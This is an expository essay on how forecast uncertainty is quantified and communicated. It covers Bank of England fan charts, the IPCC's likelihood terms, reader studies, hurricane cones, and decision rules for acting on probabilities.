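The Bank has published fan charts of inflation and growth since the 1990s. A line or narrow band shows the most likely path, and shaded bands around it spread out with the horizon. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes how the Bank drew them at the time of his review. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Bank had asked him to examine its forecasting after the inflation surge. The procedure had three steps:

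1. Staff took the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020, and set the width of the fan from them.
2. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could widen or narrow the fan if they thought the present unusually uncertain or calm. They rarely did.
3. More often, the committee skewed the fan towards the side where it saw the greater risk.

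The darkest band was meant to contain the outcome 30% of the time, and the whole fan 90% of the time.

The curve behind each fan consists of two halves of normal curves with different widths, joined at the most likely value. Suppose that the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the lower half and 1.5 for the upper. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, and the mean is

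2 + √(2/π) × (1.5 − 1) = 2.4%

The committee's view of the risks therefore changed the mean forecast by 0.4 points without changing the most likely one.

The fans were based on actual errors, so they covered every kind of surprise in the record, including oil prices and wars. A climate projection's range for a single scenario leaves out the corresponding uncertainty about emissions. But one large miss can make a fan much wider. If 19 past errors are 0.6 points each and the twentieth is 8, the typical error rises from 0.6 to 1.9 points. Forecasters must then decide whether to expect another miss that large in the next few years.

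*Censored density forecasts*, by James Mitchell and Martin Weale, offers a partial solution. Their method fits a curve to ordinary errors and records extreme ones only as lying beyond a threshold, so the exact size of a crisis no longer affects the width of the forecast range. Its forecasts outperformed the Bank's official ones after the financial crisis and the pandemic. The method still depends on crises being about as frequent in the future as in the record.

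### How often outcomes fell inside the fans

The economist Kenneth Wallis concluded in 2004 that the Bank of England's early fan charts for inflation had been too wide, with too many outcomes near the middle. The charts of early 2008 gave little probability to the inflation and growth of the following year, during the financial crisis, and the Bank afterwards widened its growth fan and skewed it downwards. The inflation peak of 2022 was far outside the range shown in the mid-2021 charts.

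A fan chart based on forecast errors from a quiet period will be far too narrow in a turbulent one. If the Bank had used only the errors in its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 2015–19, a 90% band would have extended about 1 percentage point to either side. If errors were normally distributed and their typical size was that of 2022–25, this band would contain only about a fifth of outcomes. The Bank based its actual fans on a longer record that included the financial crisis.

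Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the whole distribution rather than counting how often outcomes fell within a range. They calculated where each outcome fell in its fan, as a percentile. If the fans are reliable, these percentiles are spread evenly, as in a flat rank histogram. The inflation fans passed a joint test over all horizons. The growth fans passed when the test gave more weight to short horizons, but failed when it gave more weight to long ones.

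The inflation forecasts passed the test, but this is only modest evidence that their bands are correct. Thirty years contain just ten separate three-year periods, and one inflation shock affects many overlapping forecasts. Even if the ten outcomes were independent, all ten would fall inside a correct 90% band about one time in three, and the same result would be unremarkable for a band that should have been labelled 95%.

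Aikman and colleagues also built an alternative with quantile regression, which fits a separate formula to each percentile. In their formulas, expected inflation, oil prices and a tight labour market raise the upper end of the inflation range more than the rest of it. The range therefore changes with economic conditions, as an ensemble's spread changes with the weather. The Bank's fans were generally more accurate for inflation. The regressions did better in the tails for growth, though the reported differences for both tails together were small.

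### What Bernanke criticised and what the Bank does now

Bernanke accepted past forecast errors as a reasonable starting point for the fan charts but recommended abolishing the charts. He judged from his interviews and observations that the committee's changes to their width and skew had little or no explicit basis in data and conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also shaped the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the risks to growth and unemployment.

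Consistent fan charts would require hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke considered impractical. Bank staff assembled each forecast from many models and adjusted it by hand, and they could not repeat weeks of meetings for every simulation. Computing power can hardly be the obstacle, since COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, had 18 observed variables, compared with about a billion numbers in ECMWF's weather model.

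He also objected that the central forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and the government would do only what it had announced, even when the committee expected something else. In August 2022, for example, the Bank assumed that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although most people expected it to, and forecast high inflation and a long recession. Like a climate projection, the forecast described what would follow from its assumptions, but many readers took it as the Bank's view of what would happen.

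The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it has not fully adopted the one on fan charts. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, October 2025) announced that the fans would stay "for now" and would be based only on past forecast errors. The committee now describes the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the fans. In November, the Bank added detailed scenarios with illustrative interest-rate responses (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*).

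War in the Middle East then disrupted energy markets. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The July report describes an accompanying data file with both a central projection and scenarios, which suggests that the Bank has resumed publishing a central forecast.

In his speech *Central reservations* (2026), committee member Alan Taylor defends both the central forecast and the fan chart. He argues that removing the chart doesn't remove the uncertainty, and that scenarios alone can't supply a probability distribution. Judging by the options market, Bank staff placed the most severe April scenario at roughly the 95th percentile for energy prices, but a reader who saw only three lines could not have known that. Taylor's argument supports publishing some kind of distribution, but it doesn't address Bernanke's complaint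 about how the committee chose the skew. The Bank has addressed that complaint by dropping the adjustments.

Taylor combined three sizes of energy shock with three strengths of response from wages and prices, which gave nine paths. In the first year, the paths differed almost entirely because of the energy shock. The response of wages and prices made a clear difference only in the second and third years. A committee can therefore learn little from the first year about which response is under way, which is a problem because its decisions take a year or more to have their full effect.

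### A century of growth

For century-long projections, economists estimate uncertainty by studying how growth has varied over long periods or by asking experts, because there is no record of past errors in such forecasts from which to draw a fan chart.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In simplified form, their model is

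log income of a country = common trend + the country's own gap

The common trend drifts, and changes in its growth rate can last for decades. The gaps between countries and that trend tend to close, but for some countries this happens so slowly that it might not be visible in a century of data. If 1% of a gap closes each year, half of it remains after 69 years. In a world total, the gaps of different countries partly cancel out, but uncertainty about the common trend remains.

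Combining the countries gave narrower ranges than using each country's history alone, but the paths for the next 100 years still "exhibit very wide uncertainty". Growth projections for estimates of the social cost of carbon had to extend to 2300. The researchers who prepared them censored the tails of the distribution because they were so wide at 100 to 300 years, according to the appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy 20 times as large after 300 years, so small probabilities of extreme growth can dominate an average. Censoring the tails makes the calculation manageable, but researchers must use judgement to decide where to do it.

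Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared an expert survey with a statistical method in 2018. Their main estimate for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. At 2.1%, income per person in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level. It would be 2.4 times that level if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times if growth were one standard deviation higher.

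They inferred a chance of more than 35% that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those of the highest climate scenario then in use. That estimate now looks too high, because the designers of the new climate scenarios consider such high emissions implausible. The growth range may still be reasonable, since the error was in the step from growth to emissions.

Experts learn from the same history that statistical models are fitted to, so the two are not fully independent sources, but experts can also allow for developments without precedent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% by 2030. If AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth to rise to around 4% by 2050. An economy growing 4% a year becomes 2.7 times as large in 25 years, compared with 1.5 times at the 1.7% in typical long-run forecasts. A model fitted to twentieth-century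 data can produce such an acceleration only as a rare drift in the trend.

### Equations, structure and people

Climate models start from undisputed physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, and their developers disagree mainly about clouds and other small-scale processes. Economic models also obey exact rules, such as the rule that one person's spending is always another's income. But these rules do not determine how much people spend. That depends on how people behave, which economists describe in several competing ways. The Bank of England's COMPASS model assumed that households and firms plan rationally and that long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%. Inflation in the model therefore always returned to target eventually, so part of the levelling-off in its simulations resulted from these assumptions.

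Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Warming can also move the climate outside the range in which a formula for clouds was tuned, but the physics of water droplets does not change in response to policy.

Nor do they read forecasts. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes be correct even though people react to it, if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Take an invented case in which workers who expect higher inflation demand higher wages, so that

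inflation = 1 + 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 2% comes true. A forecast of 3% produces inflation of 2.5%, so the published error is only half a point, although the forecast itself raised inflation by half a point. If the central bank responds to a high forecast by raising interest rates, the effect can go the other way:

inflation = 5 − 1.5 × forecast

Here too, 2% is the only forecast that comes true, and a forecast of 3% leads to inflation of 0.5%. The warning looks badly wrong because policymakers acted on it. Judging a forecast by its outcome alone can therefore mislead in both cases. Taylor describes a real example of this circularity, in which the Bank's forecast depended on the interest rates that market participants expected, and they studied the forecast for hints about those rates.

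Climate projections can also change what they describe, since governments may cut emissions because of them. This feedback affects the emissions scenario but not how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, so researchers can still test that part of the projection. In economics, people's reactions to a projection are part of the system that the model has to describe.

### Epidemic forecasts as a second comparison

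Epidemics combine a well-understood mechanism with human behaviour. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows roughly as

I(t) = I(0) e^(gt)

where g is the growth rate. If the starting count is 20% too low, the forecast stays 20% too low however fast the outbreak grows. An error of 0.05 per day in g makes it wrong by a factor of 2.7 after 20 days. As with incomes in 2100, the rate matters more than the starting level. Growth slows when fewer people remain to infect or when people avoid one another, and forecasters find the timing of the second hard to predict.

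Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 27 models with a naive baseline that used little more than the latest numbers. Two thirds of the models beat the baseline, and an ensemble of all available models was the most consistently accurate. The error of the probability forecasts was three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. It would have been 4.5 times as large if it had grown with the square root of the horizon, and about 500,000 times as large if it had doubled every week without a ceiling. The match with the square root may be a coincidence, because the number of deaths changed greatly over the period, but the error clearly did not keep doubling every week, or even nearly that often.

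Epidemiologists turned to projections for longer horizons. In March 2020, Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public changed their behaviour. Both did within days, so the actual death toll does not show whether the projection was accurate.

### Which lessons transfer

The methods for handling uncertainty transfer well. Economists can score distributions with the CRPS, as Aikman and colleagues did when choosing their formulas, and check whether 90% bands contain 90% of outcomes. They can also rerun a failed forecast with actual energy prices to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the model.

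The butterfly effect is only an analogy when applied to economies. No one has measured an error-doubling time for an economy that would support a forecasting limit like the one for weather. A forecast range that widens with the horizon is not evidence of chaos, because independent shocks also widen it. Large ensembles of slightly different starting states would miss most of the uncertainty about an economy in 2100. A more useful ensemble would vary the average growth rate and the model's assumptions about behaviour, though nobody can say with much confidence how widely to vary them.

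## How ranges are worded, drawn and understood

Most people who use a climate projection read a sentence in a report or look at a chart, and never see the probability distribution behind it. They then use that sentence or chart to make decisions, such as how large to build a drain or how to vote on a budget.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's authors grade thousands of findings with a shared vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define two scales. Likelihood gives the probability of an outcome:

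| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors who have a more exact figure should preferably give it. "About as likely as not" means a probability near 50%, and authors are not supposed to use it when they don't know the probability.

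A result that depends on two likely steps may not itself be likely. If soils have a 70% chance of becoming drier, and crops have a 70% chance of failing in drier soils, the chance of both is 49%, or "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to grade a cause and its effect separately.

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It describes how much the authors trust a finding, given the quality and amount of evidence and how well the sources agree. It is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance of being right, though it can be misread that way. Authors should give the probability of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it, and they then don't need to state their confidence.

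This rule can leave planners without a probability for rare disasters that would be extremely harmful to misjudge. In 2007 the IPCC called a large abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability below 10%. In 2021 it had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but gave no likelihood. Readers cannot tell from the two statements whether the estimated chance of a collapse went up.

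Even when the IPCC gives a likelihood, its meaning is open to dispute. Some statisticians treat a probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while others treat it as a degree of belief that evidence can change. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both kinds of statistics, so neither interpretation fits all of them. He concludes that a likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a statement, according to some method of scoring. The Met Office describes its UK percentiles in a similar way. On his reading, using a likelihood as betting odds needs a separate justification.

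### One sentence from the 2021 report

In its 2021 report, the IPCC states that under the middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, the global surface temperature in 2081–2100 is very likely to be 2.1 to 3.5 °C higher than in 1850–1900. Nearly every part of that sentence limits the claim:

| Part of the sentence | What it means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Under SSP2-4.5 | Carbon dioxide emissions stay near recent levels until mid-century, then fall | The chance that emissions will do this |
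| Global surface temperature | An average over land and sea | Any particular place; most land warms more than the sea |
| In 2081–2100 | An average over 20 years | Single hot or cold years, and everything after 2100 |
| Higher than in 1850–1900 | Total warming since the late nineteenth century | How much is still to come; about 0.85 °C had happened by 1995–2014 |
| Very likely | A probability of at least 90% | Up to a 10% chance of warming outside the range |

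The sentence omits some of the conditions behind the range. The range depends on the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity and on model runs with a fixed path of carbon dioxide concentrations, so it largely leaves out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb. It also assumes no large volcanic eruption, although at least one is likely this century, according to the same report. An eruption would cool the planet for one to three years, which could ruin a harvest but would hardly change a 20-year average.

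The sentence is still correct, but a reader who remembers only "2.1 to 3.5 °C, very likely" is treating a range that assumes one emissions path as a forecast.

### The vocabulary of the next report

Authors working on the seventh assessment still seem to be using the vocabulary of the 2010 note. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods, which the Panel has not endorsed, cites that note as the basis for confidence statements. According to the IPCC (2026), experts could review the first draft of the physical science report from 10 August to 2 October. New guidance could still appear, but authors would already have graded many of their findings.

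The framework has not changed, despite criticism. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports complaints that authors applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* objects that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment that others could not replicate. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question by fixed rules. The proposal covers evidence on how well past climate policies worked, so it would help little with projections.

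Another proposal is to use the confidence and likelihood scales together more systematically. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), who proposed it, defend it in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* against a critic who advised the IPCC not to adopt it. The same evidence can support a vague statement with high confidence or a more precise one with less. In an invented example, authors might have high confidence that a probability lies between 60% and 95% but only medium confidence that it lies between 75% and 85%. Giving both ranges would let a cautious user take the wide one, but it would make the sentence longer and more complicated.

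### How readers take the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people in Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside each term. These are the median estimates:

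| Term | IPCC's definition | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions, and without numbers the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each term could mean, and these ranges fell entirely inside the official ones 19% of the time with the table and 13% without it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

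The result for the low-probability terms probably exaggerates the problem, because double negatives may have confused some readers. The researchers had reversed some of the IPCC's statements to get enough low-probability sentences, and three of the six contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The sentences with "very likely" had no double negatives, and readers still underestimated the term, though by less.

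Budescu and colleagues later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, with over 11,000 people according to his employer, Fordham University. Most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, write that 27% of people who saw only words interpreted them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw numbers. Adding numbers doubled this share for the most extreme terms.

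Even with the range printed in front of them, 60% of people gave an estimate outside it. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that some could not keep their own opinion of the event out of their estimate. The scoring is also strict, since someone who answers 88% for "very likely" counts as wrong. Putting numbers in the text is an easy improvement, but much of the misunderstanding remains.

Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about how the IPCC should respond to the study. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need to change the current terms, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. However, policymakers who misread a term without realizing it would have no reason to object.

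### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 people in the UK, published in 2025. In one of them, 481 participants read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it:

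| | Unlikely | A small possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Readers who explained the phrase with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Readers who thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Readers who matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

The last row matters most for planning. Many people apparently use "unlikely" for outcomes outside the range of evidence, while the IPCC uses it for outcomes inside the range that have up to a one in three chance of happening.

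In another experiment, 802 people judged a statement about warming reaching 3 °C. On average, they thought 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree that this was "unlikely", 59 would agree that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 would agree that the probability was 10–33%. When the statement said that warming would "likely" not reach 3 °C, the average was 40, no higher than for "unlikely".

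The effect depends on what readers already believe. It was strong when the projection assumed low emissions and described less warming than participants expected, and it disappeared for warming under high emissions. Some participants may therefore have been reporting their own disagreement with the statement. The researchers tested members of the British public, not ministers or engineers. Still, writers can easily use "a small probability" to keep readers' attention on an event that may be worth preparing for, and reserve "unlikely" for claims that people can safely ignore.

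### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and journalists often leave ranges out because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, alone, with a numerical range, or with a remark that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* reports that readers' confidence in the number falls, "as it should", without a loss of trust in the source.

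Those figures described the present, and a projection for 2100 is a harder test. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues reported an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read predictions of sea-level rise. Giving the best and worst cases along with the prediction increased trust in the scientists, while giving only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when readers were also told that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This tempts communicators to leave out such warnings, though the ranges that omit the most will often look the tidiest.

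Readers may also take a wide range as a sign of ignorance. A projection of 0.3 to 0.9 m of sea-level rise is more likely to contain the outcome than one of 0.5 to 0.7 m, but Erik Løhre and colleagues found in 2019 that people saw wide intervals as less certain.

Trust in a speaker and acceptance of the message can also move in opposite directions. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported in 2021 that openness about the drawbacks of Covid-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept the vaccines but increased their trust. An agency that expects to issue many more forecasts has good reason to accept less agreement now in return for more trust, but one that needs people to evacuate tonight might reasonably give the instruction before the range.

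### Cones and tracks

The US National Hurricane Center draws its forecasts as a cone that widens along the storm's expected path. The cone consists of circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to have contained two thirds of the agency's forecast errors over the previous five years. At any lead time, the middle of the storm should therefore lie outside the cone about one time in three. The cone does not show how large the storm is or where it will do damage.

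Many people read the forecast cone differently. Kenneth Broad and colleagues described in 2007 how Florida residents had misread it during the 2004 hurricane season. Hurricane Charley's turn towards Charlotte Harbor surprised people whose towns were inside the cone but who had been watching the central line, which pointed at Tampa. Other readers treat the edge of the cone as a boundary between danger and safety, or think the storm will grow as the cone widens.

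A plot of separate storm tracks shows the uncertainty as a bundle of possible paths, like the members of an ensemble. In experiments by Ian Ruginski and colleagues (2016) and Lace Padilla and colleagues (2017), people looked at one of several displays and estimated the damage a storm would do to an oil rig. Those who saw separate tracks were less inclined to think that the storm would grow. But they expected more damage when a track touched the rig than when the rig was equally close to the middle of the bundle but between two tracks.

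Whether a given track touches the rig is mostly chance. If 3 of 20 randomly drawn tracks pass close enough to damage it, the estimated probability is 15%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Drawing hundreds of faint tracks would reduce the problem, and so would choosing tracks evenly spaced in probability. Neither helps if the tracks come from forecasting models of very different quality, as in many plots that circulate before a storm, because then the share of tracks that pass close to the rig is not a probability.

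People who draw climate charts face a similar choice. A shaded band around a smooth curve shows the range for each year, but it suggests that the climate will warm steadily. A few single runs drawn over the band show the cold decades and sudden jumps that a real climate would have. The edges of the band are not paths of possible futures, since no run follows the lower edge for a century.

### From a probability to a decision

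The simplest rule for acting on a probability compares the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. Suppose a warehouse owner can pay 10,000 pounds for flood barriers, and a flood without them would cause a loss of 100,000. With barriers the cost is always 10,000. Without them the average cost is the probability p times 100,000. Protection pays if

p > C/L = 10,000/100,000 = 10%

where C is the cost and L the loss. If the barriers prevented only 60% of the damage, L would be 60,000 and the threshold would rise to about 17%. An owner whom a single flood would bankrupt should protect at a lower probability than the rule gives, because the rule considers only average costs.

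The probability at which barriers are worth buying depends on the value of a warehouse's stock, so neighbouring owners can have different thresholds. Forecasters who publish a probability instead of a plain warning let each owner apply their own. The IPCC's broad terms are often too coarse for this. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so an owner cannot use it to decide whether to buy barriers that would be a bargain at 25% and a waste of money at 5%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment comparing words and numbers in decisions, uses 25% as the number for "unlikely".

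The rule also gives the cost of the misreadings that Budescu and colleagues measured. If a flood has a 5% chance and the owner takes "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the owner spends 10,000 to avoid an average loss of 5,000. If barriers instead cost 80,000 and a flood has a 95% chance, an owner who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will not buy them, and will lose 15,000 more on average than with barriers.

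### When the probability is wrong

A forecast can be unreliable, so that events given a probability of 8% actually happen 20% of the time. How much this costs depends on the user's threshold. Here are four cases for barriers that cost 10,000:

| Forecast | Actual frequency | Owner's choice | Average cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | No barriers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
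| 8% | 20% | No barriers | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 12% | 4% | Barriers | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 60% | Barriers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The largest error, in the last row, costs nothing because both probabilities are above the 10% threshold. Much smaller errors are expensive when the two probabilities fall on either side of it. A weather service can find such errors in its past forecasts and correct them. An owner who learns that "8%" has meant 20% can buy barriers whenever the forecast is 8%. Projections for the 2080s cannot be corrected in these ways because there are no past forecasts to check.

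If experts agree only that the chance of a flood lies between 2% and 25%, an owner who treats every value in between as equally likely would use the average, 13.5%, and buy the barriers. Someone who rejects that assumption can instead compare regrets, meaning the extra cost of each choice compared with the better one. Buying barriers costs 8,000 more on average than going without if the true probability is 2%, while going without costs 15,000 more if it is 25%, so buying them has the smaller worst-case regret.

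This method depends heavily on the ends of the range, even though it seems to avoid choosing a probability. Experts usually know least about the ends of a range. If the experts had put the upper end at 15%, the worst regret from going without barriers would be only 5,000, and the method would give the opposite advice.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Some researchers prefer to describe futures without saying how probable they are. In 2018, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out one such method, which uses storylines. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an event or a change in the climate could unfold, with no probability attached at the start. For example, how much winter rain the Mediterranean loses at a given level of global warming depends partly on how much the air high above the tropics warms and whether the stratospheric winds around the North Pole strengthen.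 In 2017, Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd described the effect of each combination and found that the drying was greatest when the tropical warming was strong and the polar winds strengthened.

An average over all the models would show only moderate drying, but a water manager can ask whether the reservoirs would cope with each of these cases. Storylines can also start from a past event. Researchers can simulate a past heatwave with the same winds in a warmer world, and a city can then see how its hospitals would cope with a hotter version of an event that staff remember.

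The 2021 IPCC report also covered low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Its sea-level figure of nearly 2 m by 2100 is one such outcome. Including them follows the 2010 guidance, in which Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability.

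Planners can also test each plan against many futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described this approach, which researchers now call robust decision making, in 2003. An invented example has three plans for a sea wall, with total costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage:

| Plan | Sea rises 0.4 m | Sea rises 0.8 m | Sea rises 1.5 m |
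|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| High wall | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised later if needed | 13 | 13 | 23 |

The wide foundations cost at most 3 million more than the cheapest choice. This worst regret is 15 million for the high wall and 47 million (70 − 23) for the low one. London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses the same idea on a larger scale. The Environment Agency monitors sea level and other indicators, and puts off the choice between improving the Thames Barrier and replacing it until the evidence makes a decision necessary.

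Critics object that these methods still depend on judgments about how likely each outcome is, but hide them. A city that pays for wide foundations is acting as if a rise of 1.5 m were probable enough to matter. Choosing which futures to include in the table is also a judgment, since leaving out a rise of 2.5 m treats it as impossible. Vivid stories can make an unlikely danger seem probable. Alan Taylor complained that readers could not tell how extreme the Bank of England's three scenarios were, and the same complaint applies to storylines.

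The best reply admits that a probability is involved and asks how exactly anyone needs to know it. The wide foundations cost 3 million more than the low wall if the sea rises by 0.8 m or less, and save 47 million if it rises by 1.5 m. They are worth it if the probability p of the larger rise satisfies

47p > 3(1 − p)

which means p above 6%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 30% can still agree to build them. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the method has not settled the matter, but it has shown them which number to argue about. Storylines and stress tests are therefore most useful for finding out where a plan fails. When a budget cannot cover every danger, planners still need at least a rough idea of which failures are more probable.

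### Rewriting a poor range

Here is a sentence of a kind that often appears in summaries of the 2021 IPCC report:

> By 2100, the world will very likely be 1 to 5.7 °C warmer.

Both numbers come from the report, but from different scenarios. The very likely range is 1.0 to 1.8 °C with very low emissions and 3.3 to 5.7 °C with very high emissions. Joining the bottom of the first range to the top of the second gives 1.0 to 5.7 °C, which cannot be called "very likely" because the scenarios have no probabilities. Readers cannot tell that part of this spread depends on how much people choose to emit. They also aren't told what "warmer" is measured from, and many will take "very likely" to mean about 70%.

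A clear version picks one emissions path and says so at the start. It gives the central estimate, puts a number beside the IPCC's term, and mentions the upper tail as something that could happen:

> If the world's carbon dioxide emissions stay near recent levels until mid-century and then fall, 2081–2100 would be about 2.7 °C warmer on average than 1850–1900. The IPCC judges it very likely (at least a 90% chance) that the warming would be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C. The chance that it would be higher is up to about 5%. Warming would be less if emissions were cut faster and more if they were higher. Most land areas would warm by more than the global average.

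The new version is far longer than the original and too long for a headline. An editor who must shorten it can first cut the sentence about land and the central estimate. The condition about emissions has to stay, because the IPCC never gave the range without it.
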